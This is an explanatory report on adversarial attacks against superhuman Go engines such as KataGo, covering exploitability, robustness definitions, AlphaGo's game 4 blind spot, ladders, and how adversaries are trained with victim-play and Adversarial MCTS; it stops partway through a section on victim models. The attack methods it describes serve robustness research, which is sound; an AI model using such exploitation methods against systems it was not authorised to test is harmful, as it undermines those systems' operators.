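# Whether superhuman game-playing AIs stay exploitable as they scale

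## Go engines, self-play and exploitability

A Go engine is a program that plays the board game Go. The strongest engines combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and they learn by playing against themselves. For years no human has been able to beat them in ordinary play, but they can still lose to very weak opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural-network player, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available engine. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play far above the level of the best professionals.

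The researchers then put the same adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The rank may slightly understate the adversary's strength, because it planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped it win many more games.

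A beginner beats the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats everyone else. Experiments are needed to show whether such weaknesses go away as engines get larger networks, more training and deeper search. Stating that question properly requires some knowledge of Go and game theory.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Black starts, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

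A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and cannot fill both at once. A dead group cannot make two eyes or escape, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive and which are dead long before any capture. When two neighbouring enemy groups both lack eyes, each can survive only by capturing the other, and the group with more liberties usually wins this capturing race. Occasionally neither side can attack without losing its own stones, so both groups stay on the board (a seki).

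In a ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. A player who wants to recapture must first move elsewhere, typically making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Superko rules extend the ban to moves that restore any earlier whole-board position.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, each player scores the points their stones occupy plus the empty points that only their stones border. White receives a bonus, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties.

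Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Engines need an automatic procedure, and Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) describe the one used in these matches in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. An algorithm removes only the stones it can prove are dead. Every remaining stone counts for its colour, and an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. If the game stops too early, a player can therefore lose a large territory because of a few stray stones that any human would consider dead.

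To even out a game of Go, the weaker player can place handicap stones on the board before play begins. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How an engine chooses a move

Most strong Go engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play. Their central neural network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Gleave and colleagues compare the policy to a human player's intuition about which moves look promising, and the search that follows to the player trying to work out what would happen next.

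That search is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one position at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each step it prefers moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the policy output favours but that it has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns it applies the same rule from the opponent's side.
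2. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it and the network evaluates it.
3. The new estimate enters the averages of every position along the path, which changes where the next walk goes.

Each such walk is called a visit. When the visits run out, the engine is more likely to play a move the more often its search explored that move. An engine limited to one visit does no search and chooses its move directly from the policy output.

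More visits usually mean stronger play, since looking ahead can correct a poor initial judgment. But at every step short of a finished game, the search relies on the network to predict which moves the opponent might make and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search has to look past them to positions where the damage is clear before its average evaluations change.

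The engine trains by playing games against copies of itself. After each batch, training adjusts the policy output to match the moves the search chose and the value output to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from in the next batch. Because both players are equally strong, the opposition gets harder as the engine improves, from random play up to levels where no human could provide useful practice.

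### KataGo and its strength

KataGo is an open-source engine of this type. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced it along with methods for training such engines with less computation. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). ELF OpenGo had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Some of the savings came from extra outputs that predict, for example, who will own each point at the end of the game. These give the network more to learn from in every game but play no part in choosing moves. KataGo also receives some hand-made information about the board, so it relies more on human knowledge than AlphaZero does, though it too learns its judgement from self-play.

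The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, had learned from about 57 million self-play games, and volunteers have since carried the training much further. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the network took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, where one V100 GPU-day is the work an Nvidia V100 chip does in a day. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later estimated 21,681 for the same network. Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the victim's training compute by the earlier estimate and 10% by the later one.

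Without search, this network plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at roughly 2,738 Elo on the scale of a website that ranks professional players, where the top human was then rated 3,845. With 8 visits per move it reaches about 3,063, within the top 500 in the world. They estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits and rated near 4,500 at 512. A lead of 600 Elo points corresponds to winning about 97 games in 100, so the best human could expect to win at most a few in 100 against the network at 512 visits. The 97.3% result came at 4,096 visits. KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 require less search, and Tseng and colleagues rate both as superhuman at 64 visits.

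Wang and colleagues derived these ratings through a chain of comparisons, not from long matches between KataGo and the world's best players. The chain starts from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals, and it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. That is probably a fair assumption for players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails for the adversary.

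### Exploitability

Ratings describe how a player does against typical opponents. Exploitability describes how it does against the worst possible one. Fix a player π, and let *u*(σ, π) be the expected result for an opponent σ who plays against it, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Let *v* be the value of the game, which is the result an opponent gets when both sides play perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = max over all σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*.

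The maximum is achieved by the best response, the opponent that does best against π. No opponent can do better against a player with zero exploitability than against perfect play, though such a player doesn't necessarily win by much or beat weak opponents quickly.

Researchers can compute the best response exactly in some small games, but Go, with around 10^172 possible positions, is too large for this. They can instead train an adversary and count its wins. The best response does at least as well as any adversary, so an adversary's result minus *v*, the value of the game, is a lower bound on the true exploitability. There may always be a better adversary that would raise this bound.

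Without ties or endless repetition, perfect play guarantees a win for either Black or White. Nobody knows which, but if the two players take each colour equally often, the advantage cancels and *v* is one half. Under those conditions, an adversary that wins 97.3% of 1,000 games shows that its opponent's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.5, or about 0.47 in win probability. The sampling error is around 0.01 either way. The maximum exploitability is 0.5, for a player that some opponent beats every time.

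A high win rate against a Go engine is less surprising than it looks. No practical engine plays perfectly, and a perfect opponent who also knew all of an engine's habits might beat it in nearly every game. A stronger ordinary engine would also establish a large lower bound on its victim's exploitability, simply by outplaying it. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots, so they track how much computation the attack needs as well as how often it wins. They also look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Such a loop is evidence that the adversary has found a specific flaw and has not just learned to play better Go.

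Evidence that a defence works is always weaker than evidence that it doesn't. A successful attack shows that an engine can be exploited. If an adversary fails against a new engine, though, the engine may be harder to exploit, or the adversary may have trained too briefly or started from the wrong place.

### Why self-play ought to remove exploits, and why it may not

There were decent reasons to expect a self-taught engine to have few exploits that are easy to find. In self-play, each side benefits from the other's mistakes. If the engine has an obvious weakness, its copy should find it and win games with it, and training should then correct it in the next version. Theory partly supports this idea. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain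 is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

The best-known idealised version of self-play is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly adopts the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Rock-paper-scissors shows why both the best response and the average matter. If a draw counts as half a win, the value of the game is one half. A player who always chooses rock loses every time to paper, and so has an exploitability of 0.5. Choosing each option with probability one third gives every opponent an average score of one half, so that strategy has an exploitability of zero.

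In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, which looks like steady progress, but every version is as exploitable as a player can be. Fictitious play avoids this problem because it responds to the whole history of play, and its average strategy approaches playing each move a third of the time.

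Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet paper beats rock. A perfect Go player, unlike a perfect rock-paper-scissors player, has no need to randomise, because all the stones are in view. But imperfect Go players can still form loops: the beginner beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the beginner. Some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so it was not obvious that a loop would include a player as strong as KataGo.

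Self-play in practice also explores less than it ideally would. An engine like KataGo adjusts its network in small steps, using games in which both players have the same habits and misjudgements. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, its copy does too, so the copy does not attack, the group survives, and the game appears to confirm the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave training stuck. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it largely by ruling out another one and have not tested it directly.

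### Three definitions of robustness

Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, and every engine is certain to have some weakness, so a useful standard has to specify which weaknesses count. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions, and an engine can do well on one while failing another.

An engine has **human robustness** if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. The formal definition imagines an all-knowing observer who can, at chosen moments, hand the engine's decision to a person of ordinary skill without the benefit of hindsight. If that person would consistently and intentionally turn losses into wins, the engine is not human-robust. The observer chooses the moments because it would be unfair to expect the human to know in advance when the engine is about to fail. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who make the right move for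 a bad reason. The standard is relative to a set of opponents and a level of human skill, so one can ask for amateur or world-champion robustness.

**Training-compute robustness** is the price of an attack. For an engine with a fixed amount of computing per move, its *p*-level robustness is the least training compute that yields an adversary winning at least a share 1 − *p* of games, with no more computing per move than the engine has. Dividing by the engine's own training cost gives a relative figure. At the 50% level that figure has a ceiling of about 1, because anyone who repeats the engine's training gets an equal, and equals split their games. (An attacker who can copy the network pays nothing, so the definition is only interesting when the attacker can query the engine but not read its weights.)

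A successful attack sets an upper limit on an engine's relative robustness. An early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary won 64.6% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with a patch that stopped it from passing too early. By their estimate, the adversary had used 4.7% as much training compute as the victim. The patched engine's relative robustness at the 50% level is therefore at most 4.7%. It could be far lower, because nobody can try every possible way to train an attacker.

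**Inference-compute robustness** is an engine's ability to correct its own mistakes when it has more time to think. It is measured by how fast the engine's win rate against an adversary rises as the engine gets more compute per move, using the adversary against which it rises most slowly. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let the engine play a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the engine lacks this robustness. They call this the most speculative of their aims. It needs its own definition because some of their adversaries took little compute to train and induced blunders that an amateur would avoid, but quickly became less effective once the engine searched more.

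### Why Go is a favourable case

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to be one of the easier places to achieve robustness. Go engines are far stronger than humans, whereas the failures of image classifiers and language models under attack could be blamed on limited ability, since they had struggled to surpass humans in many tasks. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves and can't tamper with what the engine sees. Playing well also doesn't inherently conflict with being hard to exploit, because perfect play would be both the strongest and the safest. An image classifier, by contrast, may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary pictures to resist doctored ones.

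Most adversarial wins against KataGo come from the cyclic attack, which gives defenders a clear target. The adversary captures a ring-shaped group that KataGo has rated as safe. A human who knows the trick can teach a novice to avoid it in a few words.

The evidence from Go has limits. The attacker can play as many games as the budget allows against an opponent that never learns from its losses. The adversary of Wang and colleagues trained on about a million games, whereas a human champion would surely have changed something after the first few losses. Wang and colleagues also concede that Go engines might be unusually vulnerable. Only attacks on strong systems in other games could settle whether they are.

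## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol and early blind spots in Go engines

Strong Go engines had shown blind spots years before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo. The most famous one led to a loss in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, in Seoul. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing the fourth game after Lee found a move it had all but ruled out.

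AlphaGo was an older design than AlphaZero or KataGo. It had separate policy and value networks, and the policy network first learned to imitate about 30 million moves from strong amateurs' games, then improved by playing against itself.

### Game 4

AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges, which let AlphaGo build a large area of influence across the top and centre of the board. Lee then invaded that area, and by move 77 commentators had begun to think his position was lost. His few white stones in the centre looked too weak to survive, and he needed to gain something from them.

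Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed directly between two enemy stones. Lee played it at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11 (letters give the column, numbers the row). That same day, apetresc (2016) opened a long discussion of the position on the Go forum Life in 19x19, titled *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. According to a second-hand account later in the thread, Demis Hassabis, who led the DeepMind team, said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the probability of the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000. The poster guessed, probably correctly, that this number came from the policy network.

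AlphaGo took about a minute to reply, as usual, and played K10. Hassabis tweeted during the game that this was a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his follow-up explanation that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo had therefore played moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before its estimate dropped. By then White's centre stones were breaking out.

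Between moves 87 and 101, AlphaGo played a series of moves much worse than its first mistake. It "basically melted down", as apetresc put it, and threw away the remaining possibilities in its position. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, considered these moves typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program tries to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When every sensible move seems to lose, it can choose a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious answer, even though the move makes the position worse if the opponent finds it.

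Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo made some good tactical moves later but never caught up, and it resigned after move 180, once its estimated chance of winning had fallen below 20%.

### Whether move 78 works

Professionals praised the wedge at once. Gu Li, one of China's best players, called it a divine move. Michael Redmond, the English-language commentator, said it was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

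The wedge probably fails against the best reply, though. Black should have answered at L10, directly below the wedge, putting the white stone in atari. Forum members collected the professional analysis over the following day or so. Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional, found nothing for White after L10. An Younggil, an 8-dan, posted a long variation that he considered Black's strongest line, and Kim had also judged it insufficient for White. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan, agreed that the wedge didn't work. Gu Li and Ke Jie, a top Chinese player, praised the move on their streams but didn't cover L10, so their praise is weak evidence against this analysis. However, one forum member passed on a variation in which White gains enough at the top and on the right to keep the game close.

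AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge wrongly, but the right answer, L10, was hard for humans to find too. An said he hadn't seen it while watching the game. Lee was losing when he played the wedge, and according to a forum member's translation, he said he could find no other move and was puzzled by all the praise. Solomon, a strong amateur, first called the wedge a bluff but took that back because it seems to have been White's best move as well as the one most likely to provoke a mistake.

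### The policy and value outputs

Two things have to go wrong for an engine to lose like this. The first is that the policy output gives a very low probability to a move that matters, so the search rarely looks at it. In the usual search rule, each visit goes to the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus:

bonus = *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the position so far, *n* is how many of those visits tried this move, and *c* is a constant. If all the moves look equally good, the search first tries a move when *N* reaches about 1/*P*. It would therefore try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 only after roughly 10,000 visits to that position, which is only one branch of a much larger tree. AlphaGo had probably examined the wedge very little when it chose move 77.

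Ormerod gave a similar explanation, that the search had discarded the critical line as irrelevant. In a passage that the blogger Keith Lyons quotes, he supposed that the policy network could find an ordinary tesuji (a clever tactical move) as quickly as a strong human can. But he thought this one was so rare that even most professionals would miss it, and a network trained on human games would naturally give it a low probability. Forum members disagreed about how rare it was. One called the wedge a basic tactic that AlphaGo should have found, and another replied that the black stone at M11 made it unusual.

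The wedge's low probability explains why AlphaGo failed to predict it, but not why AlphaGo replied as it did, because the search started from the new position once Lee had played the move. One poster suggested that the search was weaker than usual at this point, because an engine can normally reuse its earlier analysis of an expected move and here it had almost none. Another pointed out that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until move 87, so a longer search at move 79 would probably not have helped. I find the second point more convincing. The value network must have overrated the positions that followed AlphaGo's reply at K10, and the search did not go far enough past them to correct the error. White's best continuations may also have had low probabilities, which would have made the error last longer. The public accounts don't show how much each network contributed.

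AlphaGo may have missed another tactic in game 5, though the evidence is more mixed. Between moves 48 and 58 it lost a group of stones to a standard sequence that human players learn. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" and "didn't know a known tesuji". *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* (2016) called it hard to believe that AlphaGo didn't know the sequence, because it comes up frequently in the games that AlphaGo learned from. Redmond estimated that the sequence lost AlphaGo only about 5 points, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

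Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, reviewed the engine's data for DeepMind. In *Challenge Match*, he reports that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4" and that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. He still thought the choice foolish by human standards, but the dead stones turned out to be useful elsewhere. After the match, Hassabis (2016) acknowledged in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the apparent mistake could have been "a creative and effective new move".

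A steady estimate is weak evidence on its own, since AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances in game 4 also stayed high for several moves after its mistake. In game 5, however, later play did not contradict the estimate, which passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won.

### Delusions and how self-play should correct them

After game 4, Hassabis said that the team would work out the cause of the mistakes once it was back in London. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, later called such misjudgements "delusions". In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that some of the errors came from the human games and others from the search and the learning algorithm. He thought the system needed to correct its own errors, since he didn't expect to remove them one at a time. For him, that meant more rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns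 from the results of its own games. If an engine expects to win from a position but then loses, the loss shows that its evaluation was wrong, and training can adjust the evaluation.

Silver also argued that if self-play can correct errors wherever they come from, it should work from a random start, with no human games. He gave this about even odds of matching the earlier systems. DeepMind tried it with AlphaGo Zero, which beat the earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

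That result is strong evidence that self-play corrects many errors. It is much weaker evidence that self-play corrects delusions an engine shares with its copies, since these may go unpunished. The old AlphaGo also played its normal game rather than looking for weaknesses in the new one, and a weaker player doing that would lose whether or not the stronger one had blind spots.

### Ladders

Ladders are a simpler blind spot, and one that engines kept for longer. A ladder is a chase that human beginners learn in their first lessons. Suppose Black is attacking a white stone:

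1. Black puts the stone in atari, so that it has one liberty left.
2. White extends by adding a stone on that liberty. The group now has two liberties.
3. Black fills one of them, chosen so that White can only extend in a zigzag. The group is in atari again.
4. The two sides repeat these moves diagonally across the board. At the edge White runs out of room, and Black captures the whole group.

The fleeing white group escapes if there is already a white stone in its path. When the group reaches that stone, it connects to it and gains liberties, so Black can no longer put it in atari. Black is left with a long line of badly connected stones, and White can often threaten two of them at once. A player who misreads a ladder usually suffers a large loss and sometimes loses the game.

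Human players read ladders by following the diagonal with their eyes. This is harder for the neural networks in these engines, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, layer by layer, because the outcome of a ladder may depend on one stone at the far side of the board. Moving that stone by a single point can reverse the result. AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders only late in its training. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two public engines built on the same approach, still misread ladders after they had become very strong.

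Search helps less with ladders than one might expect. Almost every move is forced, so there are few branches to consider, but a ladder that crosses the board can last for more than 50 moves. If the policy output gave each correct move a probability of 80%, for example, the probability of the correct sequence after 30 moves would be 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. Most visits would have gone to other lines by then, and the engine would be relying on value estimates from halfway through the ladder, where the network is least reliable. Self-play may not supply many examples either, because a player who sees that a ladder fails for them won't start it, so strong players seldom play one out to the end.

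KataGo deals with this by using ordinary code to follow each possible ladder before the network evaluates a position. The code marks the stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, and the network receives these marks as input, so it only has to learn what to do about them. The AlphaGo that played Lee also had hand-built ladder inputs, which AlphaGo Zero dropped to learn without human knowledge of tactics. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's changes to AlphaZero protect it from some known weaknesses of such engines, which was one reason they built their attack on top of KataGo.

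Ladders were an easy weakness to fix because they were already well known and a short program can usually work out who wins one. The same approach doesn't work for a blind spot that nobody has noticed or that is hard to describe in code.

### Errors and exploits

Lee won a game because AlphaGo misjudged one position and he was skilled enough to take advantage. An exploit is a method for causing such errors at will, starting from an ordinary game, so a player who has one can expect to beat the same engine repeatedly.

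After game 4, Lee said he had identified two weaknesses in AlphaGo: it was less good with Black, and it handled unexpected moves badly (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Fan thought that a second win might mean Lee had "found the key to defeating AlphaGo". Lee opened game 5 by taking territory, drawing on what had worked in game 4, but he lost. The game wasn't much of a test of whether he had found a way to beat AlphaGo, because it was only one game and Lee had asked to play Black, which gave AlphaGo the colour he thought it played better.

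A forum member suggested that if Lee repeated his moves from game 4, AlphaGo would probably repeat its own and lose again. Even if that had worked, Lee would have had only one memorised game, which would fail as soon as AlphaGo varied a move. Ladders come closer to being an exploit because they are a whole class of positions, and an opponent who knows that an engine misreads them can try to set one up in any game.

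Showing that a weakness can be exploited takes many games against an engine that stays the same. Timbers and colleagues (2022) provided such evidence for a replica of AlphaZero by training an opponent to beat it. According to Wang and colleagues, that opponent won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move, which made the replica at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

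## How an adversary is trained against an engine that searches

The idea behind these attacks came from work on simulated robots. Researchers took a trained player, called the victim, stopped it from learning further, and trained a new player only to beat it. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Go by combining it with AlphaZero-style training. The team whose adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero arrived at a similar method around the same time.

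### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) attacked players of two-player physical games in a robotics simulator. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block the runner. The other games are a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. An earlier team had trained the players by self-play against random old versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

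In the running game, the normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time while lying contorted on the ground, never standing up. The runner tended to fall over before the two had touched. To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, typical value in place of its opponent's real position. This "masked" runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. The original runner had therefore been falling because of what it observed, not because the adversary was in its way.

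Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to cause this. A blocker that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1% of games against the same runner.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a wrestler loses as soon as it falls. The adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary, but against two other victims the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack was weaker still when both wrestlers had four legs. The researchers suggest that a victim is easier to attack when it observes more numbers that the adversary controls. These were 24 joint positions for the humanoids and 15 for the four-legged robots. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

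Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, and one that practised against both still did somewhat worse against the normal blocker than the original had. When the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them.

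Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Suppose the adversary chooses action *a* in state *s*, and the victim chooses action *b* with a fixed probability π(*b* | *s*). The probability of reaching the next state *s*′ is then

*T*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ over *b* of π(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*),

where *T* describes the rules of the game. The left-hand side depends only on the state and the adversary's action, so the victim has become part of the environment. The adversary faces a single-player problem, to which ordinary reinforcement learning applies, and the perfect solution to that problem is the best response to the victim.

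### A learned best response that searches

The robots chose their movements directly from a network, with no search. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues gave the adversary its own search and tested it on card and board games, including Go. In seven games small enough to calculate the exact best response, they trained the adversary against opponents whose strategies were close to an equilibrium. The adversary achieved 94.9% to 99.9% of what the exact best response would have.

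The method did less well in a larger game. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 1.259 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). An older method built specifically for poker won 4.020 per hand against the original Slumbot, after its designers restricted the method's options in the early betting rounds. The two tests weren't identical, but the gap suggests that a learned adversary can miss most of what a better attack would win.

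Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero to play Go. The versions learned their value outputs in different ways, and each searched with 800 visits per move. Adversaries trained against this full search from the start won roughly 20% of games against the first version and 40% against the second. The first version was harder to exploit but weaker, winning only 23.25% of its games against the second.

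The researchers then trained the adversary on a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with 1 visit and moving up through 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. This raised its results to around 90%. The researchers do not state in the text how many visits AlphaZero used for that figure. The split mentioned earlier, with a lower win rate at 800 visits, comes from Wang and colleagues' reading of the accompanying graph.

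This victim's strength is uncertain because it is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating from its results against older programs, and got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813 Elo depending on which program they used for comparison. The best human had 3,845 on the same scale. KataGo is freely available and, with enough search, clearly superhuman, so an attack on it would be easier to interpret.

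### What the attacker can do

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the adversary can only make legal moves during a game. But the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, as often as the budget allows. The attacker cannot read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers call this grey-box access. The robots' attackers had less access, since they saw only the victim's actions.

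Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has grey-box access to it. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers did not use them, so their method should also work on an engine whose weights are secret, provided the attacker can still query it.

Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed victim by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training doesn't introduce new faults.

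Some other attacks on Go engines assume a more powerful attacker. In the same period, Lan and colleagues added two carefully chosen moves to a position and made KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the altered record implies that KataGo itself chose one of the added moves. An attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

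### Victim-play

KataGo normally trains by playing itself and learns from both sides' moves. In what Wang and colleagues call victim-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns. If it learned from the victim's turns too, it would learn to imitate the player it is supposed to exploit.

The rest of the training is close to KataGo's, except that the value output predicts the results of games against one victim. A position that any good player would consider lost for the adversary may get a value of 0.9 if this victim usually blunders from there.

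The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 KataGo network, which needs about 48 times as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. During training, the adversary searches with 600 visits per move, about as many as KataGo uses in its own training.

### The search rule

Victim-play also requires a change to the search. The standard rule, known as PUCT, decides which move each visit tries next. It adds the bonus described earlier for AlphaGo to the move's average result so far:

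score(*m*) = *Q*(*m*) + *c* × *P*(*m*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*m*)).

Here *Q*(*m*) is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move *m*, and the other symbols mean the same as before. On its own turns, the searching player tries the move with the highest score. On the opponent's turns, it tries the move for which *Q*(*m*) minus the bonus is lowest, because what is good for the opponent is bad for the searching player.

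A move that the search has not tried yet has no average. KataGo gives it the average value of the current position, minus a penalty:

*Q*(untried) = *Q*(current position) − β × √(total policy probability of the moves already tried),

where β is another constant. As the search works through the plausible moves, the penalty grows and the remaining ones become less attractive.

This rule treats the opponent as a player with the same network and judgement. That is correct in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but badly wrong in victim-play, because the adversary would assume that the victim sees every trap the adversary sees.

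Wang and colleagues therefore use Adversarial MCTS, which keeps PUCT on the adversary's turns and replaces it on the victim's turns. In the basic version, called S for "sample", the search runs the victim's network on the position and samples a move from its policy output. The averages and visit counts include only finished games and positions where it is the adversary's turn, presumably so that the victim's mistaken evaluations don't distort the averages.

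### A small search by hand

Suppose the adversary can choose between a quiet move and a trap. The adversary's value output is 0.20 after the quiet move, whatever the victim does. After the trap, it is 0.90 if the victim makes a mistake and 0.10 if the victim replies correctly. The victim's policy output gives the mistake a probability of 0.8 and the correct reply 0.2.

In this example, the adversary's policy output gives the quiet move 0.7 and the trap 0.3, and *c* is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, each visit covers one adversary move and one victim reply before the network evaluates the result, and the first two visits try each move once. The victim's replies in this table are one possible set of random draws.

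| Visit | Score of quiet move | Score of trap | Move tried | Victim's reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | quiet | any | 0.20 |
| 2 | – | – | trap | mistake | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.11 | trap | mistake | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.07 | trap | correct | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | quiet | any | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.80 | trap | mistake | 0.90 |

At visit 3, for example, each move has been visited once. The quiet move scores 0.20 + 0.7 × √2 / 2 = 0.69, and the trap scores 0.90 + 0.3 × √2 / 2 = 1.11, so the search tries the trap again. The correct reply at visit 4 lowers the trap's average to 0.63, and the next visit goes to the quiet move because its bonus has been growing.

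After six visits, the search has tried the trap four times, with an average of 0.70, and the quiet move twice, so the adversary will probably play the trap. With more visits, the trap's average would settle near 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74.

An ordinary search would reject the trap. On the victim's turn, it looks for the reply that is worst for the adversary. If the adversary's own policy output gives each reply a probability of 0.5, one of the first ten visits to the trap goes to the mistake and nine go to the correct reply. The trap's average is (0.90 + 9 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.18, which is below the quiet move's 0.20. Rejecting the trap makes sense against a good player, but this victim would have made the mistake four times out of five.

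### What better models of the victim cost

Version S assumes the victim always plays directly from its policy output. If the victim also searches, it might find the correct reply every time, and the true value of the trap in the example would be 0.10. Wang and colleagues tried two models of the victim that are more accurate.

| Version | What the search does on the victim's turn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
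| S | draws a move from the victim's policy output | one evaluation of the victim's network for each new position |
| S++ | averages the policy output over rotated and reflected boards, then draws a move | up to 8 times as much as S to simulate the victim |
| R | runs a search as the victim would | multiplied by the number of visits the victim uses |

S++ averages the network's outputs over the eight symmetries of a Go board, counting the unchanged board, because KataGo does the same when it chooses a move. A perfect player would judge all eight versions of a position alike, but a network's outputs differ slightly between them, so averaging gives a steadier result.

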